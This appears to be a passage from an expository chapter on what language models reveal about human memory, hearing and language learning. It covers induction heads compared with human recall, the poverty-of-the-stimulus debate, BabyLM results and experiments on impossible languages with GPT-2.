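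Ding and colleagues examined some of the mouse's wiring, using a map of connections between neurons whose responses were also known. Neurons that received a connection tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that sent it. To show that the mouse shares the network's mechanism, researchers would still need to find that a two-part neuron gets signals about fine detail from one side of its patch and signals about coarse patterns from the other.

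### Copying in a network and recall in people

One comparison between language models and human memory examines *induction heads*, which are attention heads that help a model use information from earlier in a text. Suppose a model reads the random sequence "light, cat, table, water, light, cat". Its induction heads can help it predict "table" next by finding the earlier "cat" and copying the word that followed.

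People show a related habit when they recall a list of words in any order they like. After recalling "cat", they are more likely to recall a word that was near it in the list than one from further away, and more likely to go forwards than backwards. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, in which a person's mental context changes gradually as they study the list:

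new context = *ρ* × old context + *β* × current word

Suppose *β* is 0.7. Then *ρ* must be about 0.71 to keep the context's overall strength at 1. After "light, cat, table", the context contains "table" at a strength of 0.7, "cat" at 0.5 and "light" at 0.36. Memory links each word to the context just before it, so "table" is linked to "cat" at 0.7, and "water", the next word, is linked to "cat" at 0.5. When the person later recalls "cat", it cues "table" most strongly and "water" a little less. It doesn't cue "light", because "light" came before it. People do sometimes go backwards, and the full model allows for this because a recalled word also brings back the context in which the person studied it. If *β* were 1, the context would contain only the latest word, and the person would recite the list in order, much as a perfect induction head copies it.

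Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that the equations of this memory model can be rewritten as one kind of induction circuit. The circuit's first head finds where the current word appeared before and passes on that position, which a second head uses to fetch the word that followed it. Similarly, in the memory model, a recalled word brings back a context, and the context cues the next word. The main difference is that a transformer is given its position labels, while the memory model builds its context one word at a time.

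The researchers then gave repeated random sequences to 12 language models and measured how strongly each head attended to words at different distances from the earlier match. Many heads favoured words near the match, and words after it over words before it, as people did in an earlier study of 171 participants. The memory model fitted the strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.12 or less, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable values. The values of *β* that fitted the most similar heads were in a similar range to those for people.

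Next, the team removed the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model and tested the language models on ordinary text. A language model normally predicts the 500th word of a passage better than the 50th because it has more preceding text to use. In most of the models tested, this advantage shrank more than it did when the team removed the same number of heads at random.

Ji-An and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. The effect of removing heads is hard to interpret because others can take over, and the removed heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory. The heads are also being compared with a theory that psychologists fitted to people's behaviour, and that theory could be wrong about how people remember.

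Still, the work suggests new hypotheses about people, because language models can also copy using a second kind of induction circuit. This circuit first tags each word in the list with the word before it, so "table" gets the tag "cat". When "cat" appears again, the model looks for the word with that tag. This circuit needs information about position only when it attaches the tags, while the first kind also needs it during recall. Ji-An and colleagues speculate that grid-like cells could supply this information in a brain. Researchers could therefore teach rats a sequence of odours and silence those cells only during the test. If the rats still knew which odour came next, that would favour the tagging explanation.

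### Letters, sounds and the auditory cortex

Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the early auditory cortex, which processes the basic sounds of speech. Either the models have learned something surprisingly deep about speech without any audio, or the prediction has a more ordinary explanation.

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, looked for the explanation in scans of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. They measured how well the models' activity predicted the scans, then removed simple properties of the text from that activity and measured again. For example, if a unit's activity rises by 0.1 for each extra letter, they subtract 1 for a stretch of speech with ten more letters than average. The remaining activity has no linear relationship with the number of letters.

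Once the team removed such properties, the text models lost almost all their ability to predict activity in the early auditory cortex. The number of letters mattered most. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents the length of written words can predict activity in an area that responds to spoken ones. In the regions that process meaning, the text models kept most of their predictive power.

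Models trained on recorded speech showed the reverse. They still predicted activity in the early auditory cortex after the team had removed a long list of known properties, so they may contain something about hearing that researchers have yet to identify. But in the regions that process meaning, their predictions fell to chance. Before this analysis, both kinds of model had seemed to account reasonably well for both areas.

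In the 2023 paper, the team altered recordings of the model's activity, although Toneva, the senior researcher on the study, describes the method as perturbing the model's knowledge of word length. Because the model itself ran as usual, the experiment shows only which information the prediction of brain activity depended on. Unlike the change from Texas to California, it doesn't show what the model uses that information for.

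Toneva adds that her team caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, nobody would have known that finding letters was suspicious. She now trains language models further on brain recordings of people listening to natural speech. The adjusted models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, partly from properties of speech that nobody has named. She plans to examine the inner workings of these models and use what she finds as hypotheses about hearing.

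### What the extracted parts can support

Serre and Pavlick offer a hypothesis of this kind about meaning. In some language models, adding one fixed pattern to the activity for "good" makes the model produce "bueno", and the same pattern translates other words into Spanish. They suggest that the brain might also represent relations between words as fixed differences in activity. One could scan bilingual people and check whether the difference between "good" and "bueno" resembles the difference between "dog" and "perro". Any resemblance might come from the sound of Spanish, so the experiment would need to separate sound from meaning. Neuroscientists can use a circuit found in a network to decide what to look for, but they still have to test for it in brains. Serre and Pavlick think the exercise is worthwhile even if the brain works differently.

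A feature may also be a product of the dictionary rather than something the network uses. In the two-unit example, the network stored Texas and law separately. A dictionary with room for a fourth direction might add one at 0.5 and 0.87, the pattern for a passage about Texas law. Describing that passage would then take one feature with a strength of 1 instead of two with a total strength of 2. The penalty favours the new entry, so a researcher would report a "Texas law" feature that the network never used as a unit. Lindsey and colleagues found a Texas feature that also responds to law and government, and it contributed to the answer about Austin, where law was irrelevant. They group related features by hand, call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy", and expect better methods to replace the one they used.

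Interventions are the best defence against this, because changing a feature that the network doesn't use should not change its answers in the predicted way. They aren't a complete defence, partly because some of the effects inside the network follow automatically from how researchers make the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the effect on the final answer. They also often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect. In one case, activating the features for an unfamiliar name failed to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, although the circuit suggested that it might. They take such results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

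The method's limited coverage is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the explanations leave out most of what the model was doing. For example, the tracing treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another, which is what the comparison with human recall is about.

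How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. A psychologist looking for a new theory of mental arithmetic needs only one circuit that is clear enough to test on people, such as the one for 36 + 59. Someone claiming that a whole language model works like a human mind would also have to account for the other three-quarters of the prompts.

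## What language models show about how humans learn language

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born knowing part of it. For a long time nobody could test this by building a learner without such knowledge, because no machine learned grammar well. Language models now learn it well, and linguists disagree about whether that refutes Chomsky.

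### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "The girl will sing" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child who hears many sentences like this might settle on the rule "move the first 'will'". But for "The girl who will sing will dance", that rule gives the ungrammatical "Will the girl who sing will dance?" Moving the last "will" works here, but it fails for "The girl will help the boy who will dance". The correct rule depends on how the words group into phrases. Speakers move the "will" that comes after the subject, which can be a long phrase such as "the girl who will sing".

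Children hear few sentences that could teach them this. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and give a figure of 0.22% from their own study. Yet children consistently follow the correct rule by about four and a half. Chomsky's argument, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus, generalises from such cases:

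1. Children reliably arrive at the correct rules of their language.
2. The sentences they hear also fit many incorrect rules, and few or none of those sentences rule the incorrect ones out.
3. A learner without inborn knowledge of grammar could not reliably choose the correct rules from such evidence.
4. Children therefore have inborn knowledge of grammar.

The third step would be false if a network with no built-in grammar could learn the correct rules from no more language than a child hears. Inborn knowledge of grammar would then be unnecessary for learning those rules, though children might still have it.

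Some linguists support the third step with a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold about a learner that hears only correct sentences and guesses which language they come from. Suppose it guesses that speakers can put any number of "very"s before "good", when the real limit is three. Every sentence it hears fits the guess, so it never discovers the mistake. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that Gold's assumptions probably don't hold for children. A learner that makes predictions can also learn from what it doesn't hear. If a language model gives some probability to a fourth "very", but a different word always follows the third, training lowers that probability.

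### Piantadosi and Chomsky

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach. In a passage quoted in Open Education Alberta's *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?*, he writes that their success "is a failure for generative theories", the family of theories Chomsky founded. His reason is that engineers didn't have to build in any of the principles that are necessary according to these theories.

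The same chapter replies that researchers can't tell what a network's success refutes until they know how the network works. Some researchers have reconstructed a sentence's tree of phrases from the internal activity of BERT, an early transformer. If models learn something like a linguist's grammar, their success supports Chomsky's description of what speakers know, even if it undermines his account of where that knowledge comes from.

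Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made the opposite case in The New York Times, also in 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). Chomsky thinks people have a universal grammar, an inborn limit on the languages they can learn, and that this limit lets children learn so fast. A system that could learn any language would explain neither the limit nor the speed. Orr and colleagues made a similar complaint about Centaur.

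Piantadosi's argument therefore depends on how much text a model needs, and Chomsky's on which languages a model fails to learn.

### A child's share of words

Ganguli estimates that engineers train a modern language model on about ten trillion words, while a person is exposed to about a hundred million, a hundred thousand times fewer. Someone reading at an ordinary speed for roughly eight hours a day would need about 240,000 years to read ten trillion words. Yang and colleagues report estimates that children hear between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. A commercial model's fluency therefore doesn't show that anyone could learn grammar from the evidence a child has.

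The gap may have causes other than a lack of inborn grammar. Ganguli points out that no child could learn much from an adult who recited random sentences from the internet and revealed the next word each time. Adults choose what to teach and when, and children run experiments of their own.

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have tried to close the gap by training models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the first round's winners did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on far more text.

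*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the winners of the first three rounds. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the best BLiMP scores, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their majority answer is right 96% of the time. For the fourth round, in 2026, the organisers added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

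GPT-BERT's training was not much like how a child learns language. Only about 10% of its text was speech to children, and about a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model. Competitors are also allowed to train on the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model given 100 million words can train on a billion in total. GPT-BERT also learned partly by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a listener has only the words so far. GPT-2, which predicts each word only from those before it, scored 75% after 100 million words.

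BLiMP mostly tests grammar that is common in everyday sentences, so its scores provide little evidence about the cases in Chomsky's argument. Yang and colleagues built a test, PoSH-Bench, from four of those cases. One is that English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" Nobody explains this to children, but by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65%. It did hardly better than chance on questions with two auxiliary verbs, like the one about the girl who will sing, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

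Yang and colleagues conclude that inborn grammar is not the only possible way to learn these rules, because their networks beat chance without it. But the third step of the argument is about learning the rules *reliably*, and 65% isn't reliable. The researchers also built three kinds of bias into the networks, two of them specific to language. These biases improved the networks' general grammar but didn't consistently help with the four cases.

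A failure by one kind of network doesn't prove that children need inborn grammar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that learned to turn statements into questions by moving the first auxiliary verb. When other researchers used the same data with a different training goal, their networks learned the correct rule, which is based on phrases, without any added grammar. Most such successes come from artificial data, but they show that a network's failure can be due to its training goal.

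Bazin and colleagues also found that training models on speech to children made no consistent difference. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. The researchers take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. The evidence from children is mixed, though. Being spoken to directly seems to help children learning English, but Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them.

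### Words from one child's camera

Children also see what people are talking about. Images have not yet helped models in BabyLM. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no 2024 entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' own models. Vong and colleagues (2024) had more success with a narrower problem, learning what words refer to. They used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

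The researchers paired frames from the video with what adults were saying at the time. They trained a network to give matching frames and utterances similar internal activity, and mismatched ones different activity. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network comes to associate the two. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some objects in pictures unlike any in the video.

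This is good evidence that a general learner can pick up word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in assumptions about what words refer to. It doesn't show how children learn which "will" to move. Unlike a child, the network had the help of people who had already transcribed the speech into separate words. It also benefited from the child's choices, because the camera pointed wherever he turned his head.

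### Building impossible languages

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim about impossible languages by altering the BabyLM text according to rules that no human language is known to follow. They trained GPT-2 from scratch five times on each version. The table shows some of the rules applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". It uses whole words for simplicity, but the researchers moved the pieces of words that GPT-2 works with.

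| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Shuffle every sentence at random | very his He bookshelf cleans messy |
| Shuffle all sentences of the same length in the same way | messy He bookshelf his cleans very |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Reverse the sentence | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Replace the verb's ending with a marker four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

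The researchers measured learning by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. Ordinary English always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffling had the highest, followed by shuffling according to length. But the reversed languages came close to English, and the language with the delayed marker was closer still.

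Kallini and colleagues looked at the delayed marker more closely because linguists often say that no human grammar counts words. They compared it with a version of English that has the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". GPT-2 predicted the marker better in this version, though it learned the counting rule too. To find where the network represented singular and plural, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a sentence with a plural subject. The network processed singular and plural in much the same way in both languages, but learned to do so sooner when the marker came right after the verb.

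Chomsky and his co-authors were therefore wrong to claim that models learn all impossible languages as easily as real ones. But the models failed most clearly on badly scrambled text, and linguists care more about whether a learner treats rules based on counting words differently from rules based on phrases.

### Objections and newer experiments

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiment on counting changed two things at once. One marker is next to its verb, while the other is both at a distance and placed by counting. The distance alone could explain the difference. Hunter proposes comparing two languages in which the marker is separated from the verb:

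- **Counting:** "He clean it with a big S red broom"
- **Phrases:** "He clean it S with a big red broom"

In the second language, the marker comes after the object of the verb, however long the object is. If GPT-2 learned this rule more easily than the counting rule, it would show a bias that linguists attribute to people. Researchers would need to construct the languages carefully, since linguists don't always agree on where a phrase ends.

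Bowers and Mitchell argue that the languages GPT-2 had trouble learning were simply more complex. A randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn, and one shuffled by sentence length has a different word order for each length. They think the languages GPT-2 learned easily, such as the reversed ones, are enough to rule out GPT-2 as a model of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the original study, reply that every altered language was harder for GPT-2 to learn than English. They add that a model can be informative without sharing all of people's limits.

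*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the experiment to nine languages, with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. In most comparisons, the learning curves for the real and altered languages were almost the same. In seven of the nine languages, GPT-2 did no better on the real language than on a version with the first and third words of every sentence swapped.

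Ziv and colleagues divided text into units differently from Kallini and colleagues and changed some training settings, which might explain why their results differed. They argue that a real explanation of why some languages don't exist shouldn't depend on such details. The results do seem to vary with the set-up. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 did much worse on reversed text than on natural text, though the researchers trained only one model on each.

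*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language is harder for GPT-2 when the words that best predict the next one are far back. In most languages, those words are close by, so the researchers created languages that move them farther away. For example, if ABC and XYZ are two patterns, the sequence ABCXYZ keeps each pattern together, while AXBYCZ interleaves them, so the useful clue is always two symbols back. Interleaving more patterns moved the clue up to nine symbols back.

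GPT-2 eventually learned all these languages almost perfectly, but it took longer when the clue was further away. A model that sees the symbols on both sides of a gap didn't have this delay. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's preference for nearby clues may come from predicting in one direction. People also hear words in order, so the preference might have a similar source in both. Such a bias would suit language without being knowledge of grammar. But the invented languages had only six symbols, and learning a language more slowly is a much weaker limit than being unable to learn it.

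### What people do with impossible languages

The experiments on machines are now far more extensive than those on people. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) note that it would be deeply unethical to raise a child on an impossible language. Adults can learn one in a laboratory, but only after they have already learned a possible language.

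*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an early study that taught Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, both Berber and Epun, an invented language with some impossible rules. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues scanned people's brains as they learned real and impossible rules, and found that the two kinds of rules involved different brain regions. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the people in Musso's study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and as accurately as the real language.

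If people can learn impossible rules too, a model's ability to learn them doesn't distinguish it from people. Chomsky's supporters can reply that people learn such rules as puzzles, without using their faculty for language. The brain scans fit that reply, and so do Kallini and colleagues' findings about GPT-2, which handled both kinds of rule in much the same way. Comparing how people and models learn the rules would be more informative than asking only whether they can. Linguists would also need to agree on which languages are impossible. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) call Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the altered languages arbitrary.

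### Models of possible sentences

Ladyman and Nefdt defend a more modest role for language models. They argue that a scientific model can capture what is possible in a system without showing the mechanism behind it. Kepler's laws describe the paths of the planets and imply that Venus must go through phases like the moon's, but they don't include gravity. Similarly, a language model could be a good guide to which sentences are possible in English even if it produces them quite differently from the way people do.

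Some evidence comes from sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". A network that researchers trained on this task in 2016 chose the correct verb form 99% of the time overall and 82% of the time when four misleading nouns separated the subject from the verb, so it had evidently learned more than to match the verb to the nearest noun.

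A sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, like Chomsky's nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". A language model may give it a lower probability than an ungrammatical sentence about something ordinary. Tests such as BLiMP reduce this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences.

A deeper objection, from the philosopher Gabe Dupre, is that what people say also reflects their memory, slips and purposes, so a model of what they say isn't a model of the grammar in their heads. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that predicting text is unlikely to reveal the mental mechanism, but they hold that speech does contain some information about grammar. Children's learning supports this claim, since children have to work out their particular language from what people say.

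A language model can also accurately predict which sentences are possible in a language without predicting which languages are possible for humans. GPT-2, for example, can learn which sentences are correct in English and still learn reversed English almost as well. It would then be useful for studying English, but not for explaining why no community speaks English backwards.

### From what is learnable to what children do

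If a network learned the rule for forming questions from as much speech as a child hears, that would show that the speech contains enough information for that kind of learner, but not that children use the same information.

Researchers could narrow the gap by recording as much as possible of what several dozen children hear from birth, then training a separate network on each child's recordings, in order and only once. They would remove different kinds of sentence from the training text to see which ones a network needs to learn the rule for questions. Yang and colleagues have already varied the direct evidence in their training text in this way.

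Researchers can't remove sentences from a child's life, but they can add some. They could randomly assign three-year-olds to hear either stories full of the sentences that the networks needed to learn the rule or equally long stories without them. If the first group learned the rule sooner, by about as much as the networks predicted, that would be good evidence that children learn from the same clues. If the extra sentences made no difference, the children might already have heard enough of them, so the researchers would have to look at those who had heard the fewest beforehand. If even these children learned the rule at the usual age and gained nothing from the stories, they must be getting it from somewhere else, and inborn knowledge would be a more plausible source.
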